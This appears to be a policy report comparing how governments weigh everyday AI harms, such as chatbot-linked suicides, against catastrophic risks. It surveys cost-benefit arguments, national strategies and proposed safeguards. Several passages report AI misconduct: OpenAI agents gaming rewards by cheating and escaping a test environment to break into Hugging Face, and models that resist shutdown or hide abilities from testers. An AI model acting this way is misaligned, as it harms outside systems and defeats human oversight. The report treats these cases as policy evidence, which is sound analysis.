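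The probability of an attack depends on how many people would try, how likely each is to succeed, and how much AI improves those chances. The trial helps estimate only the last of these. Suppose the yearly probability without AI is 0.01% and the trial's ratio of 1.4 applies to a whole attack. The probability with AI would then be 0.014%, still far below the 0.2% needed for a tie. Even the top of the ratio's range, 2.62, would raise it only to about 0.026%. The starting probability, which the trial did not measure, matters more.

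The trial is also a rare check on expert forecasts. In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. Both predictions were too high. The forecasters also expected AI to more than double the chance of success, and it did not. Nine successes are too few to show that experts usually exaggerate the effect of AI, but the result is a reason for caution with estimates that nobody can check.

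### The economic case for spending more

Some economists and philosophers argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, even unlikely ones. Shulman and Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to argue this for the United States, without relying on the interests of future generations.

They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They then list measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that these would lower the chance of such a catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. The calculation goes as follows:

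1. In a world of nine billion people, a catastrophe that killed five billion would kill each American with a probability of at least 5/9. The measures therefore lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
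4. Economists count a future benefit as worth less than a present one. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, at the government's highest discount rate of 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

That is well above the $400 billion cost. With figures they consider more realistic, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

The argument's weak point is the assumed reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley support with a thought experiment but no data. On their cautious figures, the measures are worthwhile only if they lower the risk by at least about 0.06 percentage points. Most of the money would go towards pandemics, and at most $10 billion towards AI. On the same figures, that $10 billion would be worth spending if it reduced the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is a very small reduction, but nobody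 can measure whether a research grant has achieved it.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers only AI. He starts from the $10 million that American agencies typically use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per head. He also points to Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its economic output in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk.

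In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones also shows when the best policy is to spend nothing. In rough terms, he multiplies three numbers:

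- the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5);
- the number of years of spending (10);
- the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP (0.6).

Spending is worthwhile if the product is above 1, and here it is 3. If the risk of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and the government should spend nothing.

He then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. On average the best amount was 8.1% of GDP a year, but in 33.1% of the runs it was zero. The average depends heavily on the range of risks Jones assumed, which was 0% to 2%. When he raised the top of the range to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. He told Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is". He was sure only that it is far more than anyone spends now. One per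 cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, about 31,000 times CAISI's 2026 budget, although Jones means spending by society as a whole, not by one agency.

Both arguments show that preventing catastrophes may be worth more than it costs, but they don't compare it with preventing everyday harm, so they can't establish that it does more good. A cheap rule that stopped chatbots from encouraging suicide could have a better ratio of benefits to costs.

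### Can anyone trust such numbers?

Critics think calculations like these present guesses as measurements. An essay on AI risk in Breakthrough Journal, an American magazine on technology and the environment, criticises "seemingly precise and empirical claims" about catastrophe. Its two authors, who have no special expertise in AI, spent years disputing predictions of environmental doom. They would rather examine the steps that lead to a disaster, as they do with the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents had learned in training that undetected cheating was rewarded. The agents then had impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing resources and a badly secured test environment, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards.

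This approach is useful because it gives officials something to fix, but it does not make the probability small. Any company that trains such agents could again run badly secured tests and reward cheating, and someone still has to judge how often that will happen.

The value placed on a human life can greatly change the result of a cost-benefit analysis. In 2004 the American judge Richard Posner assessed whether a particle collider was worth running, given a tiny chance that it would destroy the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, explains that he put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion by multiplying six billion people by $50,000 each and doubling the total to allow for future lives. He concluded that the collider had a net loss of $100 million. If he had used the $10 million per life that American agencies now use, his estimate of the cost of extinction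 would have been 200 times as high.

But a government that refuses to state a probability still acts on one. If ministers in the invented example fund the chatbot programme to save as many lives as possible, they are treating the attack as less likely than 1 in 500 a year. It is better to publish that break-even figure and let people argue about it than to hide it. Officials may find it easier to say whether the probability is above or below 1 in 500 than to name an exact number. If they cannot say even that, they have at least learned that more research could change their decision.

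Governments can justify some spending on preventing catastrophes with historical records rather than speculative numbers. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the United States could spend up to $32 billion a year on pandemic defences if these lowered the yearly risk of another Covid-19 by 0.2 percentage points. They base this on the $16 trillion that Covid-19 may have cost the country and on a record of about one such pandemic per century. There is no comparable record for loss of control of AI.

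A deeper objection is that AI may change too quickly for anyone to assign meaningful probabilities. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that multiplying likelihood by severity works only where causes are stable. Companies and users adapt to each new rule, so a rule may move a harm elsewhere without reducing it. For example, if strict limits on one chatbot sent lonely teenagers to an unregulated one, the chatbot programme would save fewer than 200 lives. Paz offers no data, and his argument weakens estimates of everyday harm as well as catastrophe. The argument is mainly a reason to monitor results and revise the rules, and everyday harm is easier to monitor because it happens often.

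### What governments owe to present victims

An expected-loss calculation counts all deaths equally, but many people think a government has a stronger duty to someone who is already suffering. A mother whose son died after months of conversations with a chatbot can ask ministers why they let the product stay on sale, while nobody can yet ask that about a hypothetical attack.

The duty is strongest where the government itself causes the harm. If police arrest a man because of a false facial recognition match, the state has wronged him, and the lives it might save with a biosecurity laboratory do not excuse that. A ministry that compared harms only by expected deaths would also give no weight to his arrest, or to most discrimination and loss of privacy, however common these harms were.

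Most of the possible victims of a catastrophe are alive today, like the victims of smaller harms. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the years of life Americans would gain from preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people already alive in 2025. Nobody can say which children would die in a pandemic in 2035, but those children have as strong a claim to protection as children who use chatbots now.

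Shulman and Thornley agree that there are limits to what a government can ask of people today. Some philosophers hold that losing all future generations would be so terrible that almost any sacrifice is worth making to prevent it. Shulman and Thornley object that a government with that policy would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and health care for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would vote it out. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it is based on what people are willing to pay for their own safety.

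A government can respect both claims by setting a minimum level of protection that applies regardless of expected loss. For example, it could guarantee that anyone who loses a job or their liberty because of a biased system can challenge the decision, and then use expected loss to divide the rest of the budget.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The usual argument for treating catastrophes differently is precaution, the idea that officials should act against a possible disaster before they have proof. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) gives a strict version, in which a harm that destroys something irreplaceable has an infinite cost. Multiplying that cost by any probability above zero still gives an infinite expected cost, so no benefit could justify the risk.

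The problem with this argument is that almost anything might have some minuscule chance of ending civilisation, including measures meant to prevent that, so assigning infinite losses gives governments no way to choose between options. The argument also does not apply to most of the catastrophes that governments plan for. An attack that killed a million people would be horrifying, but humanity would survive it, so governments can still use expected loss to compare it with smaller harms.

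Irreversibility still gives officials good reason for caution when they expect to learn more soon, even if expected loss is the same either way. If a company releases a model's weights and they turn out to help with bioweapons, nobody can take back the copies. A government that delays the release by three months leaves the company free to release the model later if it turns out to be safe, though people who would have benefited from it have to wait.

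*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a physicist's paper on collider risks, argues that a cost-benefit analysis may show that a risk is worth taking but cannot show that it is negligible. A minister who accepts a small chance of disaster for the sake of economic growth should therefore say so, rather than tell the public there is no danger.

### AI in Britain's National Risk Register

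The UK Government already compares very different dangers in its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The register rates each risk by its likelihood and impact, the two parts of expected loss. According to BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), a pandemic and the loss of drinking water are rated the most severe, with a high likelihood and a potentially catastrophic impact.

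AI does not fit easily into this system. It first appeared in the 2023 edition, when Tech Monitor reported that critics accused ministers of not knowing how to respond to it. The 2025 edition treated it as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge rather than a sudden emergency. The UK Government's separate *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 such risks, including climate change, fraud, an ageing population and the effects of AI's use and capability.

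In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In his written reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not promise that it would (Jarvis, 2026). He said DSIT kept a separate AI risk register that included such scenarios and covered the full range of AI risks to security, the economy and society. He gave no likelihood or impact for any of the scenarios.

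The 2026 edition of the UK's National Risk Register added seven risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* lists cyberattacks on water supplies, digital infrastructure and police systems among the new scenarios, and notes that some could in theory cause mass casualties. Defence Online (2026) links the changes partly to AI, which is making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. Listing attacks by the system they target is a sensible way to handle AI misuse, because a water company has to prepare for the same loss of supply whether or not the attackers used AI.

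A risk register meant for emergency planners works less well for harms that build up slowly. Suicides spread over several years, for instance, are unlikely to appear in it. Putting AI among the chronic risks recognises slow harm but makes that harm hard to compare with a pandemic or a power cut.

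## Do countries outside the AI frontier rank the risks differently?

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate and no institute that can test a frontier model. AI reaches them mainly as a product that someone else built. African states and India show how this affects the way governments rank harms. China offers a contrast because it builds frontier models.

### What African governments put first

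In July 2026 Osaremen Iluobe and Kisso Selvan examined African priorities in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten governments and the African Union had issued since 2023. They also read the AI strategies of the African Union and 13 countries, including Nigeria, Kenya, Benin and Mauritania. Most African states have no AI strategy, so the sample covers the governments most engaged with AI.

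All 14 strategies scored "high" for their emphasis on economic development. They differed much more in how much attention they gave to safety:

| Attention to safety | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

Leaders' speeches can differ from their governments' written strategies. Iluobe and Selvan rate Ethiopia's strategy medium-high on safety but its speeches low, and its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said that "our slumber worries me more than AI". Neither strategies nor speeches show what a government does, and Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies often promise more than a state can carry out. The ratings are also their own judgement, and they thank attendees at a conference of the effective altruism movement, which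 counts catastrophic AI risk among its main concerns.

African governments wrote almost entirely about "proximate" safety, which deals with near-term risks from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. They wrote little about "structural" safety, which deals with longer-term risks, including the concentration of power in a few states or companies, weaker democratic control, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people.

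This distinction only partly matches the one between everyday harm and catastrophic risk. Biological weapons appear in neither definition, and a government may worry about a structural risk, such as dependence on foreign technology companies, that might never kill anyone. Kenya's strategy discusses the power of platforms and "data colonialism", so it covers structural risks more than the general finding suggests.

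Iluobe and Selvan consider the idea that safety is a luxury that governments short of clinics and electricity will address later. They accept part of this but note that disinformation and job losses are already affecting Africans. They also blame a very optimistic debate about AI and large technology companies' influence on government priorities. Regulators already know how to deal with a privacy breach, but few would know how to begin addressing the concentration of AI power.

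### Do deepfakes get attention because they reach politicians?

Iluobe and Selvan also suggest that proximate harms are more politically visible because deepfakes and misinformation often affect politicians directly, but they don't test this. If it were the main reason, governments should pay most attention where politicians have been targets, and much less to harms that rarely affect politicians.

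Altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections, and OpenAI reported attempts to use AI to influence Ghana's presidential election. Both countries' strategies rate medium-high on safety. Politicians and officials elsewhere are targets too. The World Internet Conference describes a fake video that showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from Ireland's 2025 presidential election, and a campaign in which criminals used AI-generated voices to impersonate senior American officials.

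Other evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda both held presidential elections during the study period, yet their leaders' speeches rate low on safety. The African documents repeatedly mention data privacy and algorithmic bias, although ministers are unlikely to be refused loans by a biased lending program. China has required labels on AI-generated content since 2025 even though its leaders don't face competitive elections, but they have other reasons to control political content.

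The simpler explanation is that these harms have identifiable victims and fit existing laws. Being a target may make a politician act sooner, but it doesn't seem necessary. A proper test would compare the dates of official statements with the dates of incidents, and 35 documents from 11 sources are too few for that.

### India's guidelines and the summits after Bletchley

India has a large technology industry and its own AI safety institute, but no frontier AI developer. The AI governance guidelines that its IT ministry published in November 2025 cover both everyday harms and catastrophic risks: malicious uses (such as deepfakes), discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks, loss of control and threats to national security. They emphasize harms to women and children. One of their seven principles puts innovation ahead of restraint, and they rely on existing laws instead of proposing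 an AI act.

The guidelines also recommend a national database of AI incidents, so that officials can base later rules on harm that has occurred in India. This is a sensible way to learn which everyday harms are common. But the database will provide very little information about a catastrophe until one happens, so a government that relied on it alone would rank catastrophic risk low however likely it was.

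India hosted the fourth of the summits that began at Bletchley. Their official texts gave catastrophic risk less and less space:

| Summit | Place of catastrophic risk in the official text |
|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Central to the joint agenda, alongside brief recognition of bias and privacy |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Prominent in the ministers' statement, which names help with chemical or biological weapons and systems that evade human oversight |
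| Paris, February 2025 | No specific catastrophic risk; the statement commends the earlier safety summits but concentrates on access, jobs and the environment |
| Delhi, February 2026 | No agenda like Bletchley's; trustworthy AI is one of seven themes, with access, skills, energy and science among the others |

At the Seoul summit, frontier developers made joint commitments on safety assessments, capability thresholds and how they decide whether to release a model, according to the World Internet Conference. In this respect, Seoul went further than Bletchley. Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, and British officials complained that it included too little about national security. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Delhi declaration.

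The declarations are better evidence of what countries could agree on than of how any one of them ranks the risks. Dozens of governments have to approve each text, so it tends to include only what nobody opposes, and hardly anyone opposes skills and access. The move away from catastrophic risk is also hard to attribute to poorer countries gaining a bigger role, because the biggest change came in Paris, a year before Delhi, and France is home to Mistral, one of Europe's leading AI developers.

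### China regulates chatbots and warns about catastrophe

China's main statement on AI risk is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, a national standards committee, published it on 14 September under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator. The framework sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise when people use it, and wider effects on society. It covers biased algorithms and emotional dependence on robots, as well as models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities from testers or break into real systems.

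The framework tells officials to grade risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. Innovation is the framework's first priority, but one of its five principles is to prevent loss of control and keep AI under human control at all times. The preface warns that AI is starting to improve itself, and that people may be unable to predict or control where this leads.

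Some of the risks TC260 lists would look out of place in a British or American document. It counts export controls by "certain countries" as a safety risk because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, gives two more examples, threats to official ideology and the loss of cultural diversity. It argues that the United States fears AI escaping human control, whereas China also fears AI escaping the control of state and society.

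The framework is guidance rather than law, but regulators can still use it to judge companies, according to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). It is vague on catastrophic risk. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) noted that an earlier version had called for consensus-based guidelines on the subject. The 2026 version still only promises to study them.

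China's rules on companion chatbots are binding and much more specific. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reported that five government bodies issued them on 10 April, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, so most customer-service and work assistants are exempt. Providers have several duties:

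- They must detect users in distress and intervene in a crisis.
- They must remind people who have used the service for more than two hours without a break, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026).
- They must get a parent's or guardian's consent before a child under 14 uses the service, and offer a special mode for minors, as Hunton's *China’s First Regulatory Framework for Virtual Companions Soon to Take Effect* explains.
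- They must file a safety assessment when they launch a service, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

California's SB 243 requires break reminders only for known minors and doesn't require a safety assessment, so on paper the Chinese rules protect more people. The Chinese rules reduce one everyday harm, dependence on chatbots, but add to another by restricting what people can discuss. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (Guo, 2026) reports that the list of banned content starts with threats to national security and incitement to subvert the state, and that encouragement of suicide comes second.

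Chinese institutions have explained why they put current harms first. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, the academy gave loss of control "medium-low priority" because it was unlikely in the near term, though it would be very severe. The academy gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots, which are less severe but likely.

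That ranking may already be out of date. A later issue of *AI Safety in China* reported that the same think tank added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety tests in February 2026. In May regulators named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, and have begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. On 1 September a senior official at the regulator warned about models that escape test environments and attack real systems. If the agent standard becomes binding, part of China's approach to loss of control will move from guidance to enforceable rules.

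The World Internet Conference, which China's regulator organises, ranked the risks similarly in a November 2026 report by Chinese and foreign experts. The experts judged crime, false information and failures in critical systems to be the most pressing risks today. They put catastrophic risks in a separate group because nobody knows enough about what would trigger them. The report does not represent any government's position and does not cover military AI.

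The report's most useful idea is to match the response to the harm instead of ranking all harms on a single list. The response depends on how urgent the problem is and how widespread or permanent the damage could be. Frequent, local harms such as fraud need a fast response once they appear. Slow changes to jobs and education need long-term monitoring. When the danger is urgent and the damage could be widespread and irreversible, testing has to come before release. The report sets no numerical thresholds, so two officials could disagree about how to classify a given risk.

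China has frontier AI developers, but it has binding rules for companion chatbots and mostly guidance for catastrophic risk. This suggests that having frontier developers does not necessarily lead a country to put catastrophic risk first. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and prioritise them.

### A sensible division of labour, or a stake without a say?

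Governments may be prioritizing the harms they face and can do something about. Since Kenya cannot inspect a training run in California, for example, it might focus on punishing people who use cloned voices to steal money. The World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries gives some support to this view. Only five had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy risky systems. The poorer countries were especially weak in technical testing, and a government that can't test a model might reasonably start with the people the model has harmed.

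The other reading is that catastrophes cross borders, so countries without frontier developers bear a risk that others create. Outlook India reports that even China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and one from OpenAI, could endanger his country's critical infrastructure. A hospital in Nairobi that runs the same software as one in London has the same security flaws, and possibly fewer people to fix them.

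A rough calculation gives some support to both readings. In the previous section's hypothetical attack, the two programmes tied at the probability where the expected loss was 2,000 deaths a year worldwide. If those deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, Kenya, which has about 0.7% of it, would expect to lose 14 people a year. The biosecurity programme would save 200 lives a year worldwide, of which one or two would be Kenyan.

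A Kenyan government that counted only its own citizens would therefore almost always spend the money on something else. So would a British one, since Britain has less than 1% of the world's population. India, with nearly 18%, would save about 36 of its own people a year. On these assumptions, a country's stake depends on its population, not on whether it has a frontier developer. Separate national rankings can leave everyone underprotected because each government ignores the lives it would save abroad.

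These countries find it harder to gain influence. Iluobe and Selvan cite an estimate that Africa produces less than 0.5% of the world's machine learning and large language models, and report that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Bletchley Declaration, but signing didn't give them access to test results. Iluobe and Selvan also cite research finding that safety tests designed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African conditions, partly because of the continent's many languages.

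Newer bodies give more countries a chance to take part. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, and the UN held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that China wants the UN to lead, and that its foreign ministry said in September that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. A UN-led system would also serve China's interests by diluting American influence. Countries find it easier to attend meetings than to share warnings. In the World Internet Conference's assessment, 14 of the 24 countries took part steadily in international mechanisms, but only seven had similar arrangements for cross-border warnings and joint exercises.

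Open-weight models weaken the case for leaving catastrophic risk to the countries that build AI. Anyone with enough computing power can download such a model, change it and run it without the developer's safeguards, and Chinese companies have released many of the best ones. Someone in a country with no AI developer could therefore use a very capable model to plan an attack. The developer can't shut that copy down, so the country has to rely on its own police, its cybersecurity agency and whatever laws it has passed on the use of AI.

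## Which measures protect against both?

A government that cannot settle which harms come first can still look for measures that reduce both kinds. On 18 November 2026 a committee of British MPs published a list of candidates. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes ten gaps in Britain's safeguards for AI. Nine are missing tools:

- powers to get access to models;
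- independent checks on companies' safety claims;
- controls on training and internal use;
- evidence of safety before release;
- compulsory incident reporting;
- powers to halt a model;
- safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
- liability and redress;
- protection for whistleblowers.

The remaining gap, which the committee puts first, is the lack of any definition of acceptable harm.

The MPs want an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. They also name five approaches they think must work together. Digital rights mostly help with everyday harm. Criminalising the misuse of models suits deliberate attacks, but not a chatbot that deepens a lonely boy's despair. An international convention is mainly for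 dangers that cross borders. Targeted laws against known risks and a general duty on developers to prevent harm could help with either catastrophic risk or everyday harm.

The table sorts nine measures by what they do in two cases. In one, someone uses a frontier model to carry out a cyber or biological attack. In the other, a person dies after months of conversations with a chatbot.

| Measure | Against an attack | Against a chatbot-linked death | Can one design serve both? |
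|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Warns other possible targets | Shows a pattern across separate deaths | Yes, with a fast and a slow channel |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can reveal alarming test results | Staff can reveal complaints that managers ignored | Yes |
| Access for regulators | To unreleased models and their safeguards | To conversation records and product designs | Yes, if the power covers both kinds of material |
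| Power to halt a model | Can stop an escaped agent, but not downloaded copies | Can switch off a feature or undo an update | Yes, with graded orders |
| Testing before release | Strong, because testers can measure dangerous skills | Weak, because dependence takes months to develop | Partly |
| Monitoring of use | Looks for a handful of attackers | Looks for many people in distress | Partly, since the responses must differ |
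| Liability | Weak, because damages may exceed the company's worth | Fairly strong | Partly |
| Duty to prevent harm | Covers dangers that no rule has named | Same | In law, though each harm needs its own standards |
| Age checks | Almost useless | Help minors only | No |

### Reports, whistleblowers and access

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in at its systems on 16 July 2026, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI admitted five days later that its agent had done it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If OpenAI had been required to report escapes at once, Hugging Face might have known sooner, depending on when OpenAI noticed. Hours matter after an attack because other organisations may have the same weakness. The committee also wants companies to report near misses, which is sensible because officials need to learn about catastrophic risks before a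 catastrophe happens.

A regulator can learn much less from a single suicide. Officials need many reports, each recording which version of the model the person used, so that they can see whether deaths cluster around one update. These reports can arrive monthly. But the company may never learn of a death, because it sees only that a customer has stopped logging in. Coroners, hospitals and families would need a way to report too. One office could run both channels and accept reports of a single death through either, as under the EU AI Act's rules on "serious incidents". A threshold like the one in SB 53 would exclude most deaths linked to chatbots.

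Whistleblower protection is the easiest measure to apply to both catastrophic risk and everyday harm. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) reports that former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told the committee in October that they had left over safety concerns. The MPs heard that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and the risk of losing money can all discourage staff from speaking up. An engineer faces the same obstacles whether they find that a companion bot encourages self-harm or that a model can design a toxin, so a law should protect warnings about any serious harm to people.

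Regulators' access to models is harder to use against both harms, because each requires different evidence. Investigating a biological risk requires the model itself, ideally without its filters, while investigating a death requires the conversations, the product's design documents and any internal research on heavy users. AISI has no legal right to either kind of evidence. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or any action when the company and the government disagree about a model's safety.

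Companies can also control what outsiders publish. At a parliamentary hearing on 30 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, transcript). Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but a statutory regulator could judge for itself whether a redaction was necessary.

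### Testing, monitoring and the power to stop a model

Testing before release works best when the danger is a skill that a model either has or lacks. The American AI Security Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced on 10 November, takes this approach. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the National Security Agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check a model for abilities useful in cyber, chemical, biological or radiological attacks. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

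A chatbot that makes teenagers dependent on it would pass that review easily. Testers could add simulated conversations with a distressed user, which would catch a model that openly encourages suicide. But they could not reproduce five months of growing attachment in 30 days, or observe loneliness in a simulated teenager. The committee's proposal to require a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use changed materially is useful here. It would cover a general assistant that millions of people start treating as a companion, even if the developer has not changed the model.

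A model's refusal of harmful requests can protect against both kinds of harm, because a model that gives in too easily could help an attacker and could also go along with a user's plan for self-harm. OpenAI told the committee that it had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. But OpenAI made the decision alone, by its own standard, and the MPs heard that other companies set different standards.

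Monitoring, in which software scans conversations for signs of danger, may be harder to transfer between catastrophic risk and everyday harm than it looks. To take invented figures, suppose a service has 100 million users, and its monitor catches 90% of the people it is looking for and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | People planning an attack | People in suicidal distress |
|---|---|---|
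| Among 100 million users | 10 | 100,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 9 | 90,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | About 100,000 | About 99,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 1 in 11,000 | Almost half |

An automatic message with a crisis line's number makes sense when almost half the flags are right, because it does little harm to people flagged by mistake. Reporting every suspected attacker to the police would waste police time and put about 100,000 innocent people under suspicion. A company looking for attackers needs a second check, probably by a trained person, before it does anything drastic. Companies can use the same software to look for people in crisis and for attackers, but the two jobs need different staff and rules.

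The committee's proposed regulator could pause high-risk training, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service. Suspending a whole service is right for an AI agent that is attacking a hospital. It may be wrong for a companion chatbot, because some users will be in crisis when it shuts down. A regulator could instead order the company to undo one update or close the companion feature to minors. Neither kind of order affects copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so the committee treats irreversible release as a separate gap.

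How well a power to halt AI systems protects people depends on its wording. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes an American bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face intrusion. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The intrusion that prompted the bill began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

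Age checks are the clearest example of a measure that protects against only one kind of harm. They can keep a child off a companion app, but they don't stop an adult attacker or protect a suicidal adult. The nearest equivalent for attacks is an identity check before someone can use a model's most advanced biology or hacking functions. A company could build both checks on the same system, but each check would take away some of the user's privacy, so checking everyone's identity is much harder to justify than checking a few hundred virologists.

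### Liability and a duty to prevent harm

Liability suits a chatbot-linked death fairly well, because the victim and the company are known and a court can award a sum that the company can pay. It is poorly suited to a mass-casualty attack, where families would have to show that the developer shared the blame with the attacker, and the damages could far exceed what the developer is worth. At $10 million a life, 10,000 deaths would come to $100 billion, and a developer worth $5 billion has no more reason to fear that judgment than one for $5 billion. Compulsory insurance would help, since insurers would want to see safety evidence before covering a developer, but few would offer unlimited cover.

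A general duty to prevent harm avoids the need to predict every danger. In September, senators were negotiating a draft bill that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models, and would also have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal has proposed a broader version, though she has not introduced it as a bill. Her plan would require AI companies to have a public charter and to identify and prevent both "systemic risks and public harm" (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*). The same duty would therefore cover both a bioweapon and a suicide.

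The sentence is hard to apply because no developer can prevent all harm, so a regulator or judge must decide how much effort is enough. For a chatbot, that might mean crisis referrals and limits on flattery. For a model with extensive knowledge of virology, it might mean filters and strong protection against theft. Without such standards, a company can't tell in advance whether it is complying, so a cautious one may withdraw useful products while a reckless one accepts the risk of breaking the rule.

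### How much harm is acceptable?

The committee thinks ministers should set the limits because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence and the new regulator would enforce the limits. At present, each company chooses its own threshold and judges whether its model meets it.

Britain has set such limits before. In 2001 its workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, proposed separate limits for individuals and for disasters in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. For a member of the public, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year was generally intolerable, and a risk below 1 in a million a year was broadly acceptable. For a single industrial site, an accident that killed 50 or more people was intolerable if its probability exceeded 1 in 5,000 a year.

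Having two limits is a good model for AI, but the limits would need different numbers. A chemical plant endangers the few thousand people who live nearby. If a chatbot has 10 million users, an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 means 1,000 deaths a year, which no minister could defend. Even 1 in a million means ten deaths. Among 10 million Americans, 1,400 suicides would be expected each year, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 37. Ten extra deaths would be too few to detect in the total, so officials could only check the limit by examining individual cases.

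The disaster limit has the opposite problem, because nobody can confirm from records that the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack is below 1 in 5,000. Officials would have to turn the limit into a testable rule, such as a ban on models helping novices complete certain steps towards a weapon. That would still be better than leaving the choice to companies, because Parliament could see and debate the rule.

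The government has not defined acceptable harm. By early December it had not published a formal reply to the committee, though governments normally take up to two months. In September Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Byrne that the government was still considering the full range of possible interventions. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, came closest to an answer at the hearing on 30 November, when he set out four principles that Byrne thought echoed many of the committee's. They include rapid incident reports and independent experts, possibly working inside AI companies, but they do not specify what level of risk those experts should accept. 10 Downing Street has since promised that AISI will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and that Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

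### Three bills in Congress

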